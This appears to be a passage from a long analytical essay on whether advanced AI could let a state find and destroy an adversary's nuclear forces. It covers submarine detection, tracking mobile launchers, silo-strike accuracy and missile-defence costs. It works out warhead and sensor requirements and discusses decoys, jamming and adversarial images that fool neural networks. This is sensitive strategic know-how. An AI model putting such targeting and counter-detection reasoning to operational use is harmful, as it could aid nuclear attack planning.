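An attacker can also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Tracking software already does this by keeping a limited number of likely explanations of its sensor data and discarding the rest. According to *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019), engineers mostly use one standard method, multi-hypothesis tracking, on problems simple enough that a few dozen explanations suffice. In a simple test in that paper, a faster program that kept many more explanations was clearly more accurate. Extra computing power therefore improves accuracy, at least on easy problems. But an opponent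 can try to deceive software that discards improbable explanations by making the true one look improbable.

Some approximate methods guarantee an answer within a known factor, say two, of the best possible one. Lin warns that the guarantee fails if the designers' simplifying assumptions are wrong. Even a valid guarantee may be of little use, because a set of tracks can be almost as plausible as the best one and still put a launcher in the wrong valley. But an attacker using nuclear warheads does not need a launcher's exact position, and one who cannot tell a launcher from its three decoys can fire at all four. The attacker then needs more warheads, and whether it has enough is not a question computer science can settle.

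More data can sometimes remove the need to match sightings to launchers. If a drone watches a launcher continuously from the moment it leaves its garage, there is only one track. The number of possible matches grows rapidly when sightings are sparse and ambiguous, so the attacker's difficulty depends heavily on how often the defender can break contact. Using different kinds of sensor also helps the attacker, because a decoy must then resemble a real launcher on all of them at once.

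Geist's mathematics therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his boldest statements. It shows that no computer can be guaranteed to find every hidden weapon in time regardless of what the weapons' owner does. A particular force on a particular road network could still be easy to find. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that some problems would defeat a superhuman intelligence even if an approximate solution were enough. Geist would need a detailed model of the roads, sensors and decoys to show that hunting launchers is one of these problems.

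### Choices nobody can predict

Some of Fearon's limits do not depend on computing speed. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans of attack, an enemy's AGI cannot know the result before the order goes out. Physics might allow a prediction from complete information about the coin, but the AGI would not have that information.

A defender can also use random choice to defeat prediction, though this doesn't protect against observation or an attack large enough to cover every option. Suppose a launcher's crew draws lots each night to choose one of 20 shelters, and the attacker can spare five warheads for that launcher. If all the warheads work and no sensor detects the launcher moving, the attacker has a one in four chance of hitting it, however good the attacker's computers are. Twenty warheads would be certain to destroy it, and so would one if the attacker saw which shelter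 the launcher entered.

Fearon also doubts that AGI could forecast events that depend on very many interactions, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. *The Power of Intelligence* makes a related argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless, and quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to remove them all. These are good reasons to distrust any prediction of how a nuclear crisis would end. They matter less for targeting, because an attacker only needs to know where a truck will be in half an hour.

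### The arithmetic of 110 targets

Finding most of an enemy's weapons is much easier than destroying all of them. Suppose an attack on 110 hidden targets has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^110, or about 33%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
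| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.011 |

An attacker who accepts some risk has better odds. If the chance of destroying each target is 0.99, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no more than two survive. The political dispute over damage limitation is about whether two survivors would be tolerable, which also depends on whether each is a truck with one missile or a submarine with many.

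The attacker has to reach these figures for every target at about the same time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy compares finding submarines to searching a haystack for needles and having to find them all at the same moment. Mobile launchers pose a similar problem. According to an example research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021), some will be out of sight when leaders decide whether to attack, so the attacker would have to track the whole force for days or weeks beforehand while older sightings became outdated.

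The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. If all 110 attacks instead succeeded or failed together, with a 0.99 chance of success, the chance of destroying every target would be 0.99 rather than 0.33. Shared causes of failure can therefore make complete success more likely, though any failure would be a disaster for the attacker.

A shared breakthrough could have this effect. If the attacker broke the code that launchers used to report their positions, that one breach would replace 110 separate searches, and the attack's success would depend mainly on whether the reports were genuine. A defender who suspected the breach could send false reports and ruin the attack.

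An unknown flaw could also make the estimates for every target wrong at once. Suppose exercises suggest a 0.999 chance of success against each target, but there is a one in ten chance that the enemy has an unforeseen dispersal plan that would let many weapons escape. The chance of complete success then falls from 0.90 to 0.81. Better missiles could not raise it above 0.90, because they would not counter the unforeseen plan.

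### A plan that nobody can rehearse

A government considering a disarming strike would want to know the real probabilities, and Fearon doubts that it could. The strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to stop it, so planners could not learn from mistakes as engineers do with an air traffic system, which runs every day. Planners could run simulations, but these depend on assumptions about things nobody has observed. AGI might improve the simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether it had.

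Even the parts of an attack that a state can test require many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An attacker could run some of these in secret by predicting where launchers would be an hour later and then checking. After several years it might know very well how its software performed against routine patrols, but it would know much less about where the launchers would go in a war, which decoys the enemy was saving, or whether its own weapons and crews would all work together in a real attack.

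Nobody can rehearse full-scale retaliation either, but the defender needs only a few surviving weapons and a way to order their use, while the attacker needs almost every step to succeed.

This would discourage an attack only if leaders understood it. In the same interview as Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system said to locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, or would suspect that it was not foolproof. A president who had seen the system solve famous math problems might trust it too much. A computer can check every step of a proof, but it cannot check a list of hidden launchers in the same way.

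*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch nuclear weapons. Geist expects AI to have a large effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. The deception that hides launchers could also fool the sensors that warn of an attack. Geist and Blumenthal open their article with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which an AI shows nonexistent Soviet missiles on American warning screens.

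## Technical studies of finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker's ability to find a submarine or missile truck depends on things engineers can measure, such as how far the sound of a pump carries, how often a satellite passes overhead and how fast a truck can drive. Researchers have published estimates of most of these, and generally conclude that submarines in the open ocean will stay hidden for decades. Their findings are less reassuring about mobile launchers, whose safety depends more on how well their owners use decoys and disguise.

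### Listening for submarines

Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radar waves within about a centimetre of the surface. Light reaches further, but rarely more than a couple of hundred metres even in clear water. Sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that other vessels can generally hear the pulse from much further away than its user can detect them. A hunter that wants to stay hidden therefore relies on passive sonar, which only listens. A row of underwater microphones picks up the noise of pumps, gears and propellers, and the small differences in when the sound reaches each microphone show the submarine's direction but not its distance. To work out the distance, the hunter has to manoeuvre and take more bearings,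 which is hard unless it is quieter and faster than the submarine it is following.

Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide near Okinawa, which estimated how far away American equipment could hear a Chinese submarine:

| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
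|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

AI could improve the software that decides whether a faint sound comes from a submarine. Software that is not sensitive enough misses real submarines. Searching a large area of ocean involves thousands or millions of these decisions every hour, so software that is too sensitive soon produces more false alarms than its users can handle. A program trained to tell a submarine's machinery from shrimp, storms and merchant ships could make fewer errors of both kinds.

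*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, the technologies that analysts mention most often. It finds that only applying AI to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the gain would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". It concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

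By a rough calculation, better software brings only a modest gain in detection range. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a sound a quarter as strong would detect the same submarine from twice as far away. A navy could cancel that gain by cutting its submarines' noise to a quarter, and the weather might also cancel it. According to Stefanick, background noise in the deep central part of the South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by the same rule changes the detection range tenfold. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, has recently been rising about tenfold every ten years as shipping increases. Warming water also changes how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that this will affect how well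 navies can find submarines.

Sensor fusion could combine weak signals from many microphones. If each sensor processes its own data and reports only whether it has detected a submarine, its messages can be very short, but faint evidence is lost. If all the sensors send their raw data to one computer, AI might find a submarine that no single sensor had detected, though even a more intelligent program cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. The network must then carry far more data, and the enemy can attack it. Erickson (2025) summarises writings by Chinese naval officers who want equipment to destroy or disrupt American surveillance sensors in space, at sea and underwater, on the theory that the whole system may fail if enough of its parts do. Stefanick writes that tracking software loses its targets once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

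### Why some fleets are easier to find

Owen Cote, a submarine warfare specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that geography makes some fleets much easier to find than others. American missile submarines sail straight from their ports into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese missile submarines leave from ports near the territory of American allies and have to pass through monitored waters, such as the Miyako Strait, to reach the deep Atlantic or Pacific. American attack submarines have also been better at hearing these submarines than these submarines have been at hearing them, though Stefanick thinks this advantage is shrinking.

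Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that their own aircraft, ships and minefields protect. Stefanick estimates very roughly that each country's bastions cover 3 million square kilometres, and calculates how long searching them would take. He assumes that five missile submarines are at sea, each in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and that the United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines to each area. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres, so it sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide and covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two of them would therefore take 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover one area.

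One full sweep, which takes 63 days, would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still, but a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after a time t is then 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is 63 days. This reaches 95 per cent only after about 180 days, and even then the chance of having found all five would be about 77 per cent. AI that doubled the detection range would cut the 180 days to 90. To cut them to a single day with the same number of hunters, it would have to extend the range from 10 kilometres to about 1,800. Finding the American fleet would be harder, because ten such hunters would need about 20 months to sweep 30 million square kilometres once, and its submarines are quieter.

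Most of Stefanick's assumptions favour the hunters, who face no false alarms and no opposition. However, the example leaves out their best option, waiting near a port and following each submarine as it leaves. The defender can counter this by searching the waters behind its own submarines as they go on patrol, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". This takes little effort because the defender knows where to look. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past sensors on the seabed.

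The attacker's submarines hunt for the defender's missile submarines while the defender's sensors search for the hunters, and the defender can add sensors more cheaply than the attacker can add submarines. If the sensors detect hunters at three times the rate that hunters detect missile submarines, the defender will make the first discovery three times out of four. Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine's sound and has an advertised range of over 1,400 kilometres. China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

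Stefanick concludes that protection will improve faster than detection over the next 20 years, because new sensors and drones are easier to install and supply near home than in an enemy's waters. But he assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors roughly in parallel. The balance view assumes instead that one country will pull far ahead. In that case, distance would still favour the defender, but its sensors and decoys might be years out of date.

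Britain's one patrolling submarine can hide in the open Atlantic, but an enemy that managed to follow it out of port would not need to search for it there.

### Wakes, magnetism and underwater drones

A moving submarine disturbs the water around it, and the disturbance can spread to the surface. Satellites can look for it with synthetic aperture radar, which uses the satellite's motion to produce detailed images by day or night and through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A satellite might detect these waves if it were already pointing at the right spot, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres, a normal patrol speed and depth for a missile submarine, would raise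 no detectable waves.

Wakes also leave traces of turbulence and temperature, and Stefanick is a little more open to radar being able to detect these. Chinese simulations suggest that it can under the right conditions, but that detection is much less likely when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Stefanick knows of no evidence that a satellite could reliably detect slow, deep submarines without many false alarms. AI that is good at finding faint patterns would help, though ships and currents make many similar patterns on the sea surface.

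Lasers can reach a short way below the sea surface, and a Chinese scientific project, Guanlan, caused alarm by describing its planned laser satellites as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to detect a submarine as it passed overhead. Cloud, which blocks the laser, covers the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly four-fifths of the time. Any other object 10 metres across would look like a submarine, so an enemy could cheaply fill the water with decoys. Navies have also tried to detect the flakes of paint, radioactive traces and heat that submarines leave behind, but the *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer* reports that new technology has not significantly improved these methods.

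A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Since the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects a submarine only ten times further away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary sensors can detect a magnetically well-protected missile submarine from a few hundred metres, the best quantum sensors from a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit from perhaps 10 kilometres. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of sea while staying within missile range of Russia. An attacker using sensors with a range of 5 kilometres would need about 10,000 drones in the air at all times to scan that whole area once a day, about as many as there are commercial aircraft in flight.

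The attacker could put its sensors on underwater drones instead. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of such drones could one day leave American missile submarines vulnerable. But drones have much less endurance than the submarines. In a study by China's Dalian Naval Academy, a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power supply could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, or only 560 kilometres at twice that speed, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. The drones would therefore have to follow it in relays. Stefanick assumes that each drone can signal to the next over 10 kilometres. If the submarine might go anywhere in an area of 10 million square kilometres, about 100,000 drones would have to be spread across it.

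The number of drones needed falls with the square of their signalling range, so 1,000 would be enough if they could signal over 100 kilometres. But a signal that loud would warn the submarine. AI will probably solve the problem of steering drones without human help, which Stefanick expects to become much easier within 20 years. Powering the drones and keeping their communications secret are harder problems. A drone with its own quiet nuclear reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

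### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Other analysts expect efforts to detect submarines to succeed eventually. *Transparent Oceans?*, published in 2020 by the Australian National University's National Security College, judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that AI could make them transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies in the 20th century. In this account, AI would let submarine hunters predict rather than react, as meteorologists did when they moved from observing the weather to forecasting it.

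The comparison with weather is weak because a captain can change course at random to avoid prediction. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, raise a more practical objection. Chinese articles describe a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent, but it would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a large library of enemy submarine sounds. AI learns from examples, and navies try to keep others from recording their missile submarines.

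Part of the disagreement is about dates. Stefanick's forecast is for the next 20 years and the Australian one is for the 2050s, so both could be right. The Strategist takes a position between them, that the oceans might become significantly more transparent, but not overnight. If AGI compresses decades of research into a few years, as some supporters of the balance view expect, sensors that the Australian team expected in the 2050s might appear in the 2030s. The same research would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys, though perhaps only for the country that owned the AGI.

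Defense One (2020) draws on Cote's work to argue that fears for American submarines are exaggerated, partly because detection technology develops slowly and rivals respond to it. The next American class will replace noisy mechanical gears with an electric motor. But navies keep submarines for decades, so if detection advanced suddenly, most of the fleet would still have its existing machinery.

### Watching launchers from space

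Mobile launchers lack the protection of seawater, and radar satellites can image them directly. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that computers have made nuclear forces around the world considerably more vulnerable. In their view, more accurate missiles have made hardened sites easier to destroy, and what they call a revolution in remote sensing has made hidden forces easier to find.

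Fetter and Sankaran's argument about launchers depends on radar, because ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they say occur together about 30 per cent of the time over land. Using hourly weather records for 2021, they found that satellite cameras above four American submarine and bomber bases would have had a clear view of all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

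The main dispute is about the gaps between radar satellite passes. The Stanton Foundation's example proposal criticises Lieber and Press for suggesting that a fairly small number of satellites could track mobile missiles despite regular gaps of tens of minutes. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can predict the gaps, drive during them and hide the rest of the time. A launcher can move tens of kilometres unseen in each gap. Once the attacker has lost it, more satellite passes will not help until it comes out of hiding. Radar that detects moving vehicles has a similar weakness, because it cannot pick out a launcher that has stopped.

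In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald designed several groups of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often they would detect mobile launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position grew between sightings, and how many warheads it would take to cover every place the launcher might be. He found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites, cost a few hundred billion dollars, and be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that the defender already had. He concluded that such satellites were unlikely to endanger mobile missiles in any meaningful way.

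Of the two parts of this result, the price may be less likely to hold over time. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and would be able to photograph a given place only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. However, each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, and adding one of those would have cost about $1 billion. An attacker could therefore search at most about twice the area for the same money, before accounting for inflation and cheaper launches. But a hundred small satellites would also shorten the gaps in coverage that launcher crews depend on, compared with one large satellite.

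### What a few minutes are worth

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. After 10 minutes the circle covers about 140 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so an attacker who acts in a third of the time has a ninth of the area to search or destroy.

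Both figures are smaller in practice, because a heavy launcher cannot cross every field and river. If there is only one road, the launcher must be somewhere on a stretch of 40 kilometres after 30 minutes, or about 13 kilometres after 10. Acting faster then helps the attacker only in proportion to the time saved, but there is much less ground to cover from the start. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take between several and a dozen nuclear warheads, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or leave them.

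AI can save time mainly in the analysis, because it can examine in seconds an image that a person might not reach for hours. A long-range missile then takes 20 to 40 minutes to reach the target. Suppose the flight takes 20 minutes, the launcher moves at 40 kilometres per hour, and one warhead can destroy it anywhere within 3 kilometres. If the analysis and the order to fire take another 10 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. Covering that circle takes about 45 warheads, even ignoring the overlaps needed to close the gaps between them. Eliminating the 10-minute delay would reduce this to about 20. Against a hundred launchers in open country, the attacker would need 2,000 warheads instead of 4,500, and even 2,000 is more than the United States has deployed.

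An attacker would have a much better chance of hitting a mobile launcher if it could send new coordinates to a missile in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Existing warheads also cannot steer once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. Armed drones already circling overhead would avoid the delay of a missile's flight, if they could survive the enemy's air defences. Faster analysis therefore most helps an attacker whose weapons are already close to the target, such as South Korea facing North Korea.

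### Recognising a launcher and disguising one

Image recognition also shrinks the search area by ruling places out. If the software finds no launcher on a road, the attacker can exclude that road from the search for a few minutes. This works only if the software rarely overlooks a launcher and rarely mistakes something else for one. Fetter and Sankaran note that there may be a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher, so a program that wrongly identified 0.01 per cent of them as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. A second kind of sensor could remove most of these, but not a decoy that fooled both.

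Owners of mobile launchers have several cheap ways to widen the search again. Netting hides a vehicle from cameras, but ordinary covers do not always stop radar. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) describes how a commercial radar satellite detected a North Korean submarine under a dockside awning that hid it from cameras. To hide a vehicle from both, a cover must also absorb or scatter radar waves.

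Eight convincing decoys for each launcher would cancel the ninefold gain from acting in 10 minutes instead of 30, because the attacker would face nine times as many targets. The owner can also disguise the real launcher as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran believe that satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. An attacker would have had to look for other signs, such as guards or radio messages. A state can fake messages too, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest that AI could generate hundreds of false transmissions for each real one.

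Jammers can drown out a radar satellite's signal with noise, or send back false echoes that make launchers appear where there are none. False echoes are harder to produce because the jammer must know the satellite's position very precisely. Noise jamming reveals that there is something in the area worth hiding, so a careful defender would also jam many empty areas.

Researchers have also caused neural networks to misclassify images by making changes too slight for a person to notice. An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs, and an opponent can create one without knowing the target network's internal workings. In 2020 one group defeated 13 proposed defences against such attacks. Most of this work uses digital pictures, though some researchers have fooled the vision systems of automated cars with altered stop signs. A pattern painted on a launcher would have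 to work from many angles and in all weather, and paint that fools a camera may not fool radar. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side has found a method that always works.

An attacker might not realise that its software was failing. The US Air Force tested a program that had learned to recognise a single missile in images taken at an angle. When it had to find several missiles in images taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Newer models may recognise objects far better, but they too would lack examples of any disguise that the enemy was saving for a war.

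Fetter and Sankaran's survey also covers hypersonic weapons and cyberattack, and describes most of its five technologies as useful to defenders as well as attackers. Large groups of small satellites, for example, can give a country warning and communications that are very hard to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable state to be able to hide its launchers from persistent surveillance, but they are less sure that its leaders will trust camouflage enough to resist building more nuclear weapons.

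### Secret sensors and future inventions

All of these studies use public information, and navies reveal little about what their sonar can detect. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that so little is public about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" surveillance programme that any conclusions about them must be tentative. A government that had learned to find its rival's submarines would try hard to keep this secret, as the United States did for part of the Cold War, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that no government can find them. Defenders probably keep their best decoys secret too.

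The Stanton Foundation's proposal suggests a way to partly get around secrecy when studying radar satellites. An analyst can assume that each satellite carries the best radar physics allows and follows the best possible orbit, then calculate how many satellites would be needed. Real satellites could not do better, so the analyst would not need to know the attacker's secret designs. The method does not cover spies in the enemy's headquarters or sensors that use other physical effects.

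Sanchez assessed methods that people already discuss, and the study also cannot rule out a new one that an AGI might invent. Finding submarines would probably require a new method, because radar cannot penetrate 100 metres of seawater, however cheap it becomes. Mobile launchers are more vulnerable to ordinary progress. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as AI Frontiers expects by the mid-2030s, MacDonald's estimate would fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, and launcher crews would depend almost entirely on their countermeasures.

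## Calculations of destroying silos, intercepting missiles and paying for both

Missile silos cannot move, so an attacker's chance of destroying one depends mainly on the warhead's accuracy and explosive power. Destroying silos is the part of a disarming first strike that existing weapons come closest to achieving. They do worst at missile defence, which the attacker needs to intercept missiles that survive the strike. Supporters of the balance view expect AI to improve both, mainly by making the equipment cheaper.

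### Accuracy, yield and deaths

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half of its warheads would land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, its chance of destroying the target silo is about 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). This chance is 50 per cent when R equals the CEP, and halving the CEP raises it to 94 per cent. R grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so to get the same increase without better accuracy, an attacker would need a warhead eight times as powerful.

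*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) counts 320 silos in China's three northern missile fields. Firing one warhead at each, with a 94 per cent chance of success, would leave about 20 intact. If the CEP (the radius within which half the warheads land) were cut to a third of the lethal radius R, fewer than one would survive on average, provided every missile worked. But if one missile in ten failed in flight, 32 silos would survive however accurate the others were. Sending two warheads from separate missiles to each silo would reduce that to about three and use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

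Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads to destroy silos. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press, who noted in 2017 that many countries had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, though no intercontinental missile was that accurate. At 50 metres, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, would be enough.

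Smaller warheads would kill far fewer civilians because they would produce less fallout, the radioactive dust thrown up by a ground-level explosion. Most silos are far from cities, so fallout is the main danger to civilians. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads, in which the blasts killed 100,000 to 200,000 people and fallout killed 2.2 million to 14.9 million. He estimates that a strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill tens of thousands, a toll he thinks some leaders might accept.

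One objection is that software alone cannot steer existing warheads after the missile releases them, and Pimpale expects AI to improve guidance mainly through better software. A small warhead also leaves little room for error. A 300-kiloton warhead can destroy a silo from ten times as far away as a 0.3-kiloton one, so an attacker who chose the smaller weapon would depend on untested accuracy in a war it could fight only once. Bomber bases are also targets, and they are closer to cities. In the 1986 simulation, blasts at these bases killed another 4.2 million to 6.7 million people.

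Accuracy also doesn't help if the silo's owner has already launched its missile on warning. Pimpale's attacker would therefore fire from submarines near the coast, on low, flat paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply. Stein and colleagues point out that such paths greatly reduce a missile's range and expose it to more stress and heat. The submarines would also have to approach the enemy's shore undetected.

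### The argument from cheap engineering

Govind Pimpale also wrote the AI Frontiers article on gaps in AI capability, published in June 2026. He argues there that a disarming first strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. His measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or what one side must spend to cancel each unit its opponent spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 against the defence, and the missile's owner can win the race by building more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 10 to 1 the other way. The argument runs as follows:

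- By the mid-2030s, AI will do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, such as design, systems integration and regulatory paperwork.
- This work accounts for much of the cost of missiles and satellites.
- Costs will therefore fall about tenfold for the country that leads in AI, but not for its rivals.
- The leader will then be able to afford satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that engineers already broadly know how to build.

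AI is already good at writing software, and Pimpale notes that models tend to improve in many fields at once. He is less sure about hardware design, because current models often make mistakes about physical objects, but he thinks better training data can correct this. He accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. An interceptor that must hit a missile at several kilometres a second needs test flights, and each takes time to prepare.

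Pimpale takes the breakdown of costs from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales, legal and other office work 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the products the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated the first two, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

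Pimpale replies that purchased parts contain intellectual labour too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Suppliers sell few of them, so each buyer pays a large share of the design and testing costs. But mass production spreads these costs even without AI. A $5 billion design programme adds $2.5 million to the price of each interceptor in a batch of 2,000, and only $50,000 in a batch of 100,000. For the enormous numbers Pimpale has in mind, most further savings would have to come from factories and materials.

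A tenfold fall in cost is still believable, because launch and satellite costs have fallen by more than that without AGI. Fetter and Sankaran report that the cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. An Iridium communications satellite of the late 1990s cost about $50 million to build, while a Starlink satellite, with 2,000 times the capacity, costs about $250,000.

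### Whether only the leader would benefit

The argument's weakest assumption is that rivals' costs would stay the same. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months, and expects Russia to use freely available models several years behind the best. Such models would still make Russian engineering cheaper. If costs fell tenfold for the leader and fivefold for its rival, a cost ratio of 10 to 1 against missile defence would improve only to 5 to 1. Pimpale's case is stronger if AI helps build its successors and a small lead grows, or if governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies, which he thinks they may do.

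The rival can also buy simpler countermeasures. Pimpale estimates that a country would need weeks or months to put metal mesh and cloth over the roads its mobile launchers use, while the leader would need two to four years to build satellites and drones for finding submarines, and three to five years to build missile defences. He thinks the leader's stronger AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. That is plausible where new software is enough, but it is hard to add a new sensor to a satellite already in orbit.

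Pimpale's missile defence would include about 100,000 interceptors in space at a cost of roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. That is nearly ten times as many as the 10,500 or so satellites in the Starlink network. Objects in such low orbits fall back to Earth after about five years, so factories would have to make 20,000 replacements a year, or 55 a day. He calls mass production the central technical uncertainty, because it depends on practical knowledge that factory workers seldom write down and that AI may therefore lack.

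The leader also could not hide 100,000 armed satellites, as Pimpale agrees, and this rules out a surprise attack that depends on them. The satellites would alarm every nuclear state; China protested strongly when the United States placed a single missile-defence system in South Korea. In Pimpale's other scenario, the leader openly builds an overwhelming advantage and its rival gives in without a fight, but the rival would have several years to respond.

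### Why long-range missiles are hard to stop

A missile flying the 11,000 kilometres from North Korea to Boston would take about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

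The long middle phase gives a defender the most time, but it is also when warheads are hardest to tell from decoys, because no air slows light objects in space and a balloon released with a warhead travels alongside it. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for this phase, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Four fired at one warhead would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if their failures were independent. All 44 could then engage 11 warheads and would have a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. Each decoy that the defence could not recognise would use up another four interceptors. One Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

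Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million and fit each one with tens of small "kill vehicles", which destroy warheads by ramming them. Lasers would help distinguish warheads from decoys. This may be the more promising half of his plan, because ground-based interceptors stay within reach of their targets and last for decades. But it depends on recognising decoys, a problem that the American Physical Society expects to remain unsolved for at least 15 years. That forecast does not account for AGI speeding up research, though faster research would also help the people who design decoys.

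Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids most decoys, because the missile has not yet released them. Its bright exhaust also makes it easy to see. But an interceptor has to be within a few hundred kilometres of the missile, or about a thousand for the slowest-burning ones, and for most launch sites in Russia or China that is possible only from orbit. Satellites in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment, and a defender needs a great many to be sure that one is close enough.

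The American Physical Society calculated how many the United States would need against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors, firing almost automatically | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
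| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
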